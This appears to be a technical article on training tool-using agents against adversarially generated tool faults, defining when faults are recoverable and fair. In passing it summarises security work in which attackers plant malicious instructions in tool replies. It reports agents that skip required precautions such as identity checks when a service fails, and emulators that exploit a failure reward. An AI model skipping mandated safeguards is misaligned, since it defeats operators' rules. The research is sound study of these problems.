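# Keeping adversarially generated tool faults recoverable and fair

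## Training agents against tools that are made to fail

A tool-using agent is a language model that completes tasks by calling other software, for example to search a database, book a flight, run code or pay a refund. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and each round of training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Real services are slow and expensive to call at that scale, so a second language model, the emulator, often writes the tools' replies instead. The emulator can also produce faults, which are replies that differ from what the working tool would have returned, such as a timeout, an outage or a wrong price. An agent that encounters faults in training may learn to work around them.

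One way to choose the faults is to reward the emulator whenever the agent fails. This makes it an adversarial emulator, which can search for the agent's weaknesses without human help. But it gets at least as much reward for a fault no agent could recover from as for one that exposes a real weakness. The training method therefore has to exclude unrecoverable faults while keeping pressure on the agent.

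### The loop and the reward

An agent receives a request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. It writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives values for its inputs. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the reply to the text the agent reads next. The agent then calls another tool, asks the user a question or finishes. A run is one full attempt, from the request to the final answer or action.

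When the run ends, a program or a written rule is used to check whether it succeeded. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a set of test tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, uses programs that inspect the state the agent left behind and ignore what it wrote. A flight-booking run passes if the reservation has the status "confirmed" and carries the right passenger's name.

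*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the environments in which agents train, gives the standard formal model. The environment has a hidden state, which for tools includes the contents of the database and the health of each service. The agent's actions change that state, but the agent sees only observations of it. A policy maps the history of observations and actions to probabilities for the next action, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over a run. In the simplest case, the only reward comes at the end and is 1 if the checker passes the run and 0 if it does not. The hidden state matters a good deal when tools can fail, because an agent that reads "order not found" cannot tell from the message whether the order is missing or the lookup is broken, and has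 to make more calls to find out.

Much of the work on tool use trains agents with group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times and the training compares the runs with one another. In the form that Li and colleagues give, run *i* with reward *rᵢ* receives the advantage

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *δ*),

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group and *δ* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes runs with a positive advantage more likely and runs with a negative one less likely. Suppose two runs out of eight succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the task's outcome. Eight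 successes have the same effect.

### What agents miss when every tool works

An agent trained only on working tools has never practiced retrying after a failure. Its training never rewarded retrying over giving up, because no tool call failed. Deployed tools do fail. *Agent-Reflex* (2026), a training method built on observed failures, replayed agents on nine public benchmarks with production-grade tools and logged 177,700 tool replies, of which 24,510, or roughly one in seven, were errors.

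*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such errors reduce accuracy. The test intercepts the agent's first tool call and returns one of six runtime errors, among them a timeout, a rate limit and a malformed reply. The agent then gets another turn, and a correct call on that turn earns full credit. Although this is about as mild as a fault can be, the errors cut accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points on average across 21 models. Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3-32B lost 37.7 points, while the smaller Qwen3-8B lost 29.3. Other benchmarks also show accuracy falling under tool failures. In *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), it fell in 69 of 70 pairings of a model with a group of tasks.

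Zhou and colleagues sorted 808 failures from a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned tool use by reinforcement learning on clean data. In 428 of them the model made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with a slightly altered input. In the other 380 it made practically no attempt and wrote something like "the tool seems to have failed, please try again later." The same base model, trained only to imitate clean examples, lost 57.7 points to these errors, while the reinforcement-trained version lost 31.5.

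The same researchers retrained the 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with misspelt requests, decoy tools and misleading tool descriptions, but deliberately left out runtime errors. Its performance loss under runtime errors still fell by about 27%, from 31.5 points to 23.1, and the share of failures in which it made no second call dropped from 47% to 34%. They attribute the gain to greater persistence, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from 199 single-step tasks and one small model.

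*Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains recovery more directly. The method takes a run in which the agent made a bad call, appends an error message from a model that imitates runtime errors, and has the agent attempt the rest several times from that point. This also helps when every run in a group fails, which would otherwise give no training signal, because attempts that start from an informative error message tend to differ in outcome. On a multi-step tool benchmark, Qwen3-8B scored 42.75% with ordinary GRPO and 46.75% with this method. A fixed, generic error message gave only 44%, so most of the gain came from messages that explained the particular mistake. However, the tools were working and the mistakes were the agent's own, so the result is only indirect evidence about recovery from outages and wrong data.

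### Three ways to choose the faults

The oldest of these ingredients is the emulator. ToolEmu (2023) used a sandbox simulated by a language model to find risky behaviour in agents without building the tools. According to *CM2* (2026), which also trains agents on simulated tools, such simulation has since become the dominant approach. Most emulators are meant to behave like real tools. *GTM* (2025) describes one that learns to imitate real tools' replies, and *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a language model to simulate the tools and the user, write the tasks and judge the runs. Making an emulator realistic does not settle where its faults should come from.

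**Random injection** is the simplest source of faults. Before each tool call, the software draws a random number and, with a set probability, returns a fault instead of the true reply. Gupta uses preset levels, and the middle one makes 15–20% of calls fail. The simulator in *ParaAgent* (2026) uses a rule-based component to insert rate limits and network failures. *Agent-Reflex* draws from eight families of errors found in its logs and balances them so that rare kinds appear often enough for the agent to learn from them.

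The main advantage of a random injector is that it isn't rewarded for any particular outcome. However, many of its faults affect calls that don't matter, and the fault rate has to be chosen carefully. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which any tool call during training could return a message that the tool was unavailable. Agents tolerated low fault rates, but at 10% they did clearly worse on every measure, even though the final test used working tools. The paper's explanation is that too few training runs succeeded for the agent to learn what success required.

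**A prompted emulator** is a language model that rewrites a tool's true reply according to instructions, so it can fit the fault to the situation. Its weights stay fixed. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to disturb some runs with tool errors, truncated output, wrong information or irrelevant detail, and with vague or inconsistent users. Qwen3-8B trained this way succeeded on 36.4% of retail tasks under noise, compared with 31.8% after the same kind of reinforcement learning without noise. It also scored about one point higher on noise-free retail tasks.

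The proportion of disturbed runs mattered more than these averages suggest. Chen and colleagues normally left at least half the runs of each task free of inserted faults. On food-delivery tasks under noise, agents trained on this mixture succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 16% for agents trained without noise and 13.25% for agents trained with noise in every run. So faults can harm training even when they aren't designed to defeat the agent.

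**An adversarial emulator** learns which faults to write. Let the agent attempt a task *K* times under a fault and succeed *k* times. The simplest reward for the emulator is then

*R* = 1 − *k*/*K*,

or 1 minus the agent's success rate. A fault that stops three runs out of four earns 0.75. Nobody has to label faults as good or bad, and the supply follows the agent as it improves: once the agent has learned to retry after a timeout, timeouts stop paying and the emulator has reason to look elsewhere. Neither a random injector nor a fixed prompt adapts like that unless a person or a schedule adjusts it.

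Several systems use the agent's results to shape its training without going this far. *SENTINEL* (2026) analyses failed runs and writes new tasks that target the recurring errors. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains the simulator itself on the agent's success rate, but the simulator's reward is highest when the agent succeeds about half the time. Both systems generate tasks in which the tools work correctly.

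The closest published system comes from security. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and a defender together, both starting from Qwen3-8B. The attacker writes the user's request, the tool definitions and the tools' replies. The defender attempts the task several times. A judging model gives each attempt +1 or −1 for safety and +1 or −1 for fulfilling the legitimate part of the request, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average score. This reward is equivalent to *R* above, apart from the scale of the scores, because GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels constants such as the 1. Joint training made the defender more robust to attack and preserved its general ability to use tools.

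These attacks only partly resemble ordinary tool faults. One of the six kinds, misinformation, can look very much like a tool that returns a wrong value. The other five involve malicious instructions or harmful requests, which an agent can often defeat by ignoring or refusing them. When a request is harmful throughout, the defender can always win, because a safe refusal earns full marks, but an agent whose tools are all down may have no way to succeed. The attacker also writes its replies before the run begins, whereas an emulator of live tools answers each call as it comes.

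Two other security projects use parts of the same approach. *Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for making a group of agents fail by altering a few tool replies, but it does not train the agents. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains both agent and adversary, but the adversary plants hostile web content and the model that simulates the web stays frozen. No published system seems to train an emulator of ordinary tool faults on the agent's failures. Predictions about how such an emulator would behave are therefore inferences from these attacks and from older adversarial training in settings such as mazes and robot control.

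### A refund and seven faults

A small shop makes the differences between faults easier to see. A customer asks for a full refund of order 1042 and does not mention the price, which was $80. The agent has four tools:

- `get_order` takes an order number and returns that order's price and any refund already paid.
- `list_orders` returns the same details for all of the customer's orders.
- `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount, and pays at once. A second call pays a second time.
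- `escalate` passes the case to a human employee and ends the run.

The checker passes the run if the shop's accounts show exactly one refund for order 1042, of exactly $80, so a run that ends in `escalate` with nothing paid scores 0. With working tools, the task takes one call to look up the order and another to refund $80. Each row of the table changes one thing about this setup.

| Fault | What happens |
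|---|---|
| A | `get_order` times out once, then works. |
| B | `get_order` is down for the whole run. `list_orders` works. |
| C | `get_order` and `list_orders` are both down for the whole run. |
| D | `get_order` returns a price of $60 with no sign of an error. `list_orders` returns $80. |
| E | Both lookups return $60 with no sign of an error, and nothing else available to the agent shows the true price. |
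| F | The tools report that order 1042 never existed. The checker still expects a refund of $80. |
| G | `issue_refund` pays the $80, then reports a timeout. |

The three sources of faults would produce these rows at very different rates. A random injector that makes each call fail independently one time in five will produce A constantly. It will produce something like C only if every lookup the agent tries fails, and the chance of that is about 6 in 100,000 for an agent that tries six times. E is even less likely, because two separate tools must return the same false price. An emulator that writes every reply can produce C or E in any run.

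## What makes a fault recoverable and what makes it fair

A fault is recoverable if the agent could still finish the task after the fault occurs. It is fair if the task, its rules and its scoring still make sense with the fault in place. A fault can have either property without the other. An outage of a shop's only payment service may be fair, but it leaves the agent no way to pay a refund. If a tool instead falsely reports that the refund policy has changed, the agent can still pay the refund but can no longer tell whether it should. Both definitions need care because an adversarial emulator can earn reward from any fault that a loose definition allows.

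### Why a winning sequence of actions is not enough

Defining a task as solvable whenever some sequence of actions passes the checker is too weak. In fault E of the refund example, both lookups return a false price of $60. Calling `issue_refund` for $80 would pass the checker, but the agent has no reason to choose $80. An agent that did so would also refund $80 for an order that really cost $60, because its tools would return the same results in both cases.

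*Uniform Strategies* (2012) explains that logicians call a strategy "playable" only if it makes the same move in all situations that the player cannot tell apart. *Constructive Knowledge*, a paper on what agents can achieve with incomplete information, uses the example of a safe whose code a banker knows and a robber does not. The robber might dial the right combination by luck, but the paper says an agent has a real ability only if it knows enough to identify a strategy that works and carry it out.

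The definition therefore has to be about policies, and it has to try each policy on more than one case. Otherwise the policy "always refund $80" would solve fault E every time. Take a family of tasks with the same request, the same tools and the same kind of fault, in which the facts that the agent has to find out vary from case to case. In the refund example, that means the price. Let *D* be the distribution of those facts. Let *Π* be the set of policies that see only what the agent sees, use only its tools, obey its rules and take at most *H* steps. The faulted task is solvable at level *p* if

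max over *π* in *Π* of Pr(the checker passes the run) ≥ *p*,

where the probability covers both the draw from *D* and any chance events during the run.

Suppose that prices are whole-dollar amounts from $1 to $100, all equally likely, and that under fault E both lookups show the same wrong amount, picked at random. The best policy can rule out the amount shown and guess among the other 99, so it succeeds about 1% of the time. If *p* is 0.9, E is far from solvable. In practice the agent would do even worse. Most lookups work, so a sensible agent believes them and fails every time E occurs.

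The choice of family matters because an agent can pass a task by learning a quirk of its emulator instead of learning to use tools. For example, if the emulator always understated the price by exactly $20, a policy that added $20 would pass every run under E, and the task would count as solvable.

A fault is recoverable if the task is still solvable at level *p* from the moment the fault occurs, given what the agent has already seen and done and the steps it has left. Success here means achieving the original goal. If that goal is to issue a refund, giving credit for escalating the case may be good scoring, but it does not make the fault recoverable.

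The step limit *H* also makes it possible, in principle, to decide whether a fault is recoverable. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), a survey of software for checking probabilistic systems, reports that when part of the state is hidden, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a process can reach its goal with more than a given probability. With a step limit and finitely many actions and replies, there are finitely many policies to compare, though usually far too many in practice. The choice of threshold *p* is a judgement. A low value admits faults that even a perfect agent would usually fail, and a value of 1 excludes any fault where bad luck could make such an agent fail.

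### Solvable, solved and learnable

Nobody can search through every policy, so developers usually test whether a task is solvable by running a strong model on it. If the model succeeds without relying on luck, a solution exists. Failure is much weaker evidence that the task is unsolvable, because the model may have missed a solution.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports a case that helps distinguish failures caused by the task from failures caused by the model. The researchers gave four models 30 tasks involving real files, databases, a command line and a local web server, and inserted nine types of fault. One fault removed the agent's permission to read a file. In the standard set-up, agents could not change file permissions, and DeepSeek-V4 completed 9.7% of runs correctly under this fault. When agents could change permissions, its score on the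 same 24 tasks rose to 81.9%. The score of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, rose from 0 to 4.2%.

The change in permissions opened a new route to both models, but only one could make much use of it. Most of these tasks were solvable, since the best available model could solve them, but the small model almost never did. The small model can learn from them through group-relative training only when a group contains at least one success. If every run had the same 4.2% chance of success, about 29% of groups of eight would meet that condition. The true share is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster on a few easier tasks.

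A solvable fault that is too hard for an agent today may become useful after more training, so it makes sense to set it aside for later. Training on an unsolvable fault wastes runs at every stage, because more training will never make the fault useful.

### What changes recoverability

Whether an agent can recover from a fault depends on both the fault's **persistence and the remaining steps**. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear on each retry with probability 0.5. Suppose a lookup has this kind of fault and no substitute, and the agent has *r* calls left, one of which it needs to pay the refund. It can try the lookup up to *r* − 1 times, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.5^(*r* − 1). That is 75% with three calls left and about 94% with five. At a threshold of 0.9, the timeout is recoverable with five calls left but not with three. Even fault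 A, a single timeout, is unrecoverable if the agent has only two calls in total, because the task now takes three.

When a fault never clears, the agent needs another route, because more steps alone won't help. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, a benchmark where they could list every valid route through each task. Its faults are either temporary or permanent, and either come with an error message or are hidden in a plausible reply. When the instructions warned that tools might fail, the nine models tested recovered on average from 81% of temporary faults with an error message, but from only 38% of permanent ones.

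Models did best on tasks where one tool could directly replace another. They did worse on tasks with no alternative, and their scores also fell as the routes became longer and more entangled, so more routes did not always improve results. An extra route can make a task solvable but still hard, and it doesn't help an agent that fails to notice it. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports a consistent result. It describes a program that detects suspicious tool replies, warns the agent and lists the tools that might help. In the cases it tested, the benefit came from the list of tools, not from the explanation of what was wrong with the reply.

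**A visible error** mostly affects whether agents notice a problem. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into multi-step tasks for six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs with no inserted fault, so some of that 58.8% may be general suspicion. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, agents passed the bad value to a later tool in 42.2% of follow-up calls after silent failures, but never did so after an explicit error message.

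These figures describe how models behave, but whether a silent fault is recoverable depends on whether the agent can find evidence that the reply is false. The agent can get that evidence from a second lookup in fault D, but has no source for it in fault E. Adding an error message to E would not reveal the true price. It would only let the agent know that it lacks the price, as in fault C, where both lookups are down.

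When a tool has **irreversible effects**, one mistake can make a recoverable fault unrecoverable. In fault G, the refund succeeds but the call times out. An agent that retries at once issues the refund twice and has no tool for taking the money back. It can avoid this by first calling `get_order`, which shows that the refund went through.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied the same problem in the software that carries out an agent's actions, replaying 96 recorded model responses through several versions and interrupting them at chosen points. In 200 paired trials with a crash or a repeated request, each of the simpler versions carried out the action twice in 117 cases. The full version, which logged every action and attached a key that let the receiving system recognise a repeat, never carried out an action twice.

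Preventing duplicates did not establish whether the action had happened. When Xu switched off the step that checks this with the receiving system, all 100 trials with a crash just after the action remained unresolved. These trials used only recorded model responses, so the results concern the software, not the agents' judgement. They show why the lookup matters in fault G. If both lookups were also down, an agent could not tell a timeout after payment from one before it. If the two were equally likely, no policy could choose correctly more than 50% of the time.

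### Five tests of fairness

Recoverability alone does not make a fault good training material. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traced seven of the failures it examined (4.7%) to broken tasks, such as those that relied on dead search engines. It recommends checking before release that tasks are solvable, and adds that a valid task must also reflect work that people in the field do.

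Benchmark designers have already worked out much of what validity requires. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, propose two conditions. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and the checker should pass a run only if the agent succeeded. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) similarly calls a task valid if a program can check the result and the expected answer is correct. It notes that other researchers found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of customer-service work.

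A fault changes a task while the agent is working on it, so it can spoil a task that was valid at the start. Applied to faults, the same ideas lead to five tests:

- **The goal and the rules stay the same.** Suppose a tool reports that the shop now refunds only half the price. If the shop's policy has not changed and the checker still requires $80, the agent faces two incompatible sets of instructions.
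- **The checker's answer is still right.** An emulator may misreport the price of an order. If it changes the price itself, the correct refund changes too, and a checker written before the run will reward the wrong amount.
- **All the replies fit one underlying state.** That state can include broken services, so a false price from an outdated cache is acceptable. A refund that appears in one reply, vanishes from the next and then returns for no reason is not.
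- **A permitted route remains, or the scoring treats stopping as correct.** An agent should not lose marks for refusing to do something impossible or forbidden.
- **The fault could occur in practice.** It should resemble something that real tools do, and several faults in one run should have a believable common cause or be few enough to be a coincidence.

Ordinary fault injection maintains consistency with almost no extra work. Kraishan's software, for example, runs the tool normally and alters only the value that the agent sees, so later calls still draw on the correct state. An emulator that writes every reply lacks this protection unless its designers store the state separately. A language model may contradict its own earlier replies by accident, and if contradictions make the agent fail, the adversarial objective favors producing more of them.

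Developers can check whether faults are plausible by comparing them with records from real services. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points to MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that runs on live tool servers, where real rate limits and mismatched data formats occur without anyone inserting them. Such records also show how often faults occur together. Any one of a dozen tools might time out, but if all twelve time out in the same run, there should be an explanation, such as a network failure.

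Giving credit for stopping can reward an agent that did no work. τ-bench includes some requests that the agent is supposed to refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses, without looking up any tickets or rules, passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. A checker that accepts stopping therefore needs some evidence that the agent discovered why it had to stop.

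### Classifying the seven refund faults

The classification below assumes a limit of ten steps, a threshold of 0.9 and the original checker, which gives no credit for `escalate`.

| Fault | Recoverable? | Fair? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one timeout | Yes | Yes | A retry works. |
| B: `get_order` down | Yes | Yes | `list_orders` shows the price. |
| C: both lookups down | No | Only with different scoring | The agent cannot find the price and gets no credit for escalating. |
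| D: one lookup shows $60 | Yes, if the agent can tell which price is right | Yes, on the same condition | The other lookup shows $80. |
| E: both lookups show $60 | No | No | Nothing suggests that the price is wrong. |
| F: order "never existed" | No | No | The evidence and the checker require different actions. |
| G: payment, then timeout | Yes | Yes | A lookup shows that the refund went through. |

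Under fault D, an agent that calls both lookups sees $60 from one and $80 from the other, and nothing in either reply shows which is wrong. If both lookups were equally likely to be wrong, an agent that trusted one of them would be right only half the time. D passes the 0.9 threshold only if the agent can find other evidence of the correct amount. For example, a second call to `get_order` might return $80, or `list_orders` might include an itemised bill that adds up to $80.

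Fault E passes most of the fairness tests. Both lookups might read the same faulty price table, so E could happen, and its replies are consistent with a single state. The true price is still $80, so the checker is right. But the agent has no good way to respond. Giving credit for `escalate` would not help, because an agent that escalated whenever two lookups agreed would escalate almost every ordinary refund. Adding a receipt that shows $80 would help but would turn E into a version of D.

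Fault F is flawed whether or not the order exists in the emulated shop. If the order doesn't exist, the agent should refuse the refund, so the checker is wrong. If the order exists and the tools return false information, the checker is right, but the agent cannot learn the price and gets no credit for stopping. In both cases, training penalises the agent for believing consistent evidence.

Fault C shows that a fault can be fair but unrecoverable. Suppose the developer changes the checker so that a run also passes if the agent tries both lookups, pays nothing and escalates the case. C then satisfies all five tests, because shops do have outages and handing the case to a colleague is the right response to this one. The customer still has no refund when the run ends, so the fault remains unrecoverable. It is harder to decide how much to reward an agent for stopping, since a generous reward may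 teach it to stop too soon.

### When the only way round breaks a rule

Suppose the shop requires an identity check before every refund. The identity service goes down, but `issue_refund` still works, so an agent could skip the check and pay the $80. The definition of solvable excludes this policy because it breaks a rule, so the fault is unrecoverable unless the agent can verify the customer in some other way. But a checker that tests only the accounts would pass the run, and training would reward the agent for skipping the identity check.

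Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Detour Is the Danger* that agents often do this. They built 12 tasks in which the agent had to take a precaution before a sensitive action, such as backing up a file before editing it, scanning a document before uploading it or checking access before querying a database. They tested seven models on these tasks with no faults, with random faults and with faults aimed at the service that provided the precaution.

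The agents abandoned the precaution after the fault in 41 of 249 runs with targeted faults and in 9 of 247 with random ones. They still completed the task in 39 of those 50 runs, which a checker that checked only the finished work would have counted as successful recoveries. Agents also acted without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs when every service was working.

In a second experiment with four of the models, Ma and colleagues made the first three calls to the protective service fail but left a legitimate alternative available. They compared agents with no safeguard, agents that the software blocked from taking unprotected actions, and agents with the same block plus guidance on how to comply. They observed no loss of protection with either version of the block. GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks with the block alone and 21 of 33 when it also received guidance. Some of these faults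 were therefore recoverable within the rules, although the agent often failed to find the permitted route by itself.

The same action can be a good recovery in one setting and a breach in another. Changing a file's permissions was the successful repair in Kaynar and colleagues' test, but on a company server the lack of permission might be deliberate. Whether a fault is recoverable depends on which repairs the agent may make, so the developer has to state them, and the checker has to look for forbidden repairs.

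### Other meanings of "recoverable"

Published work uses the word in several ways, which makes it risky to compare recovery rates or to borrow another project's labels.

Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* describes a fault by its probability, its effect on the tool's reply and whether a retry can succeed. It labels temporary timeouts, dropped connections and ordinary rate limits as recoverable, and a suspended account as unrecoverable. The label ignores other ways to complete the task, so Fault B would count as unrecoverable because `get_order` never comes back, even though one call to `list_orders` solves the problem. The benchmark's published algorithm also ties the label to whether the fault is visible, since recoverable faults return an error message and unrecoverable ones silently alter the reply.

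Gupta's recovery rates cover only faults with an explicit error, so they are weak evidence of how well agents recover from wrong data. Agents that alternate between reasoning and tool calls, a design called ReAct, recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Agents that also review their own failures, a design called Reflexion, recovered from 35 of 52. In a separate comparison of fault types, the pass rate was 98.75% with timeouts alone and 93.75% with rate limits alone. Each type had 80 runs, so the difference is four runs.

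Other projects count stopping as recovery. *PALADIN* (2025), a method for training agents on examples of tool failure, lists ending the task among its recovery actions, alongside retrying and switching tools. ToolMaze counts an agent as recovered if it rightly abandons a task that can no longer be completed. That is a reasonable measure of good judgement, but it means an agent can "recover" from a fault that is unrecoverable in the sense used here.

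Each fault in Kraishan's tests occurs once and later calls work normally, so recovery is always possible. Kraishan compares the final state of a faulted run with that of a fault-free run by the same model. But two fault-free runs by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a mismatch after a fault does not prove that the fault caused it.

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, treat recovery as a matter of degree. Their measure, Expected Recovery Regret or ERR, is

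ERR(*π*) = E[*L*(*π*, *F*) − *L*(*π\**, *F*)].

*F* is the random process that produces faults. *L* is the total loss over a run, which counts unresolved failures and the cost of the text the model processes, and gives later steps less weight. *π\** is the best policy under the same faults, so ERR measures how much worse the agent does than *π\**. If a fault defeats every policy, the agent and *π\** both fail, and the difference between their losses is small. This would be useful in a training signal, because an emulator would gain little from producing impossible faults.

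The difficulty is that nobody knows *π\**. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu propose to estimate ERR from an Efficiency Score,

ES = RR / (1 + *λC*),

where RR is the success rate, *C* is the cost of a run on a scale from 0 to 1, and *λ* is 0.5. Their prediction is that ERR is close to (1 − ES)/(1 − *γ*). The discount factor *γ*, which sets how quickly later losses shrink, is 0.9, so the predicted regret is 10 × (1 − ES). They tested this with 200 simulated runs for each combination of benchmark, model and recovery method. For the weakest of five methods, the prediction was 6.88 and the observed value 7.17. For the strongest, the figures were 1.86 and 1.87. All five predictions were within 5%.

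The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers used the best policy they had evaluated in place of *π\**, and they acknowledge that this shared reference may account for some of the close fit. The results also do not match this definition of regret, unless the reference policy was missing from the comparison of five methods. The best policy should have zero regret when measured against itself, but the lowest regret among the five is 1.87.

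The estimate has a more basic flaw when used to choose faults. If a fault makes success impossible, RR and ES are both 0 and the predicted regret is 10, the maximum, but the true regret is close to zero because *π\** fails too. An adversarial emulator rewarded with this estimate would therefore get the highest reward from faults that no agent could overcome. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu intend their formula for random faults whose pattern stays the same over time, and they warn that it can fail when tools change their behaviour. An adversarial emulator changes its faults on purpose.

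## Why a reward for failure favours impossible faults

The simplest adversarial emulator gains exactly what the agent loses. This is minimax training: the adversary picks the setting that minimises the agent's return, and the agent looks for the policy that maximises its return there. The case against using it for tool faults has four premises:

1. The emulator can write faults that no agent could overcome.
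2. Those faults earn it the highest reward.
3. Training will lead it to them.
4. The agent then learns nothing, or learns something harmful.

An emulator that writes every reply can certainly produce impossible faults, and these earn it the highest reward. It is less certain that a language model would find them in training, and how much they harm the agent depends on how it learns.

### What an emulator is able to write

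An emulator can make a task impossible by accident, as well as through deliberate faults such as C and E. *AdvSim2Real* reports that its simulated web could show the agent a value that the agent never entered.

A clever adversary could exploit the reward in worse ways. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a game in which a challenger plants bugs in code and a solver tries to fix them. The challenger could add a function that fails at random, at whatever rate earns it the most reward, and then scramble the code so thoroughly that the solver cannot find the function. The solver's best response is then to do nothing. The argument is theoretical, and according to the paper, a challenger unaware of its own situation might never find this strategy.

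Developers can prevent impossible faults by restricting the emulator. If it may only insert one timeout per run, and the agent has steps to spare, it cannot create an impossible fault even when it is rewarded for failure. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) uses a similar restriction in reasoning tasks, where an adversary rewarded for failure corrupts the agent's reasoning but leaves the question intact. However, an agent trained only on single timeouts never encounters a permanent outage such as fault B, which it could learn to work around.

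Restricting an emulator to recoverable faults also leaves a milder problem, because it could keep producing the same fault. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern when searching for feasible scenes in which robot-control models fail. A search that only maximised failures found hundreds, but they clustered around a few configurations.

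### What faults A and C pay

If the agent succeeds under a fault with probability *p*, the emulator's expected reward is

E[*R*] = 1 − *p*.

Suppose the agent retries after a timeout in 70% of runs and gives up in the rest. Fault A, a single timeout, then earns the emulator 0.3 on average. The agent can only guess the price under fault C. With 100 equally likely prices, as before, a guess succeeds 1% of the time, so C earns the emulator at least 0.99. If the agent learns with practice to retry in 98% of runs, the average reward for A falls to 0.02, while the reward for C remains at least 0.99.

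Early in training, a hard but recoverable fault can get about as much reward as C, so the reward hardly separates a useful fault from a useless one. If the agent under fault G checks in only 5% of runs whether the refund went through, the average reward for G is 0.95. The probability that the agent fails all eight runs in a group is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, and the emulator then gets the full reward of 1. For C, that probability is about 92%. With more training, the agent can learn to check, and the emulator then stops getting rewarded for G, but no amount of training lowers the reward for C.

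### Whether training finds them

The closest evidence from language models comes from *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), in which one 3-billion-parameter model played both a challenger, which writes instructions, and a solver, which follows them. The challenger's reward was the negative of the solver's average score. A sample prompt after 500 training steps asks how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000 steps, the sample asks for instructions to build a submarine that dives to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank.

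That looks like drift towards impossible prompts, but the evidence is a few published samples, and Kuba and colleagues did not measure how many prompts were unanswerable. They report that play sometimes degenerated into "adversarial nonsense", though their example is a failure of the solver, which had learned to answer most requests in Python because the scoring model gave those answers high scores. The purely adversarial version still improved the model, which won 40.1% of comparisons with the original, with ties counted separately. A version that also rewarded both players for quality won 40.6%.

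Task generators do exploit flaws in their rewards. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) rewarded a generator using a small predictor of which tasks would be useful, and many of the generator's tasks came from a single family. A second predictor, meant to steer it away from that family, did worse when used alone. With it, 99.7% of the generator's tasks were valid, but the solver got 88.6% of them right on all eight attempts. The corresponding flaw in a reward for failure leads to impossible tasks rather than trivial ones like these.

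A second objection is that a language model starts out writing realistic text, and developers can penalise it for straying. Kuba and colleagues do this with a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its original probabilities, and they credit it with keeping the challenger from producing meaningless strings. How far it protects against impossible faults is a matter of arithmetic. If the penalty has weight *β*, the best policy for the emulator writes fault *x* with probability

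*π*(*x*) ∝ *π*₀(*x*) exp(*R*(*x*)/*β*),

where *π*₀ is the original probability. Suppose the original emulator writes A 1,000 times as often as C, and the rewards are 0.02 and 0.99. With *β* = 0.5, A remains about 140 times as common. With *β* = 0.1, C becomes about 16 times as common as A. A heavy penalty does keep C rare, but it holds back every other change in the emulator's habits too, including a shift towards hard faults that the agent could learn from. Nor is there anything odd about the text of fault C. Two outage messages in a row read like an ordinary bad day, so a preference for realistic text gives little protection.

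The 2025 paper on planted bugs recommends a similar compromise, grounding the challenger in real code and keeping it close to its initial, instruction-based behaviour, which means stopping well short of the best strategy. Other papers change the reward. *J-Zero* (2026) rewards its challenger for valid and varied tasks as well as for low solver scores, so the challenger no longer benefits from solver failure alone.

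### What the agent learns from a task it cannot win

A model learns nothing from group-relative training when every run in a group fails. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a real case in which eight attempts at a task with a code interpreter all failed. Five ran out of room after making at most one call, and three pursued a wrong method until they reached the turn limit. The training signal was exactly zero for all eight, even though these mistakes were quite different.

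For a task that the agent passes with probability *p*, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the chance that a group of *G* runs carries no signal as

*p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ.

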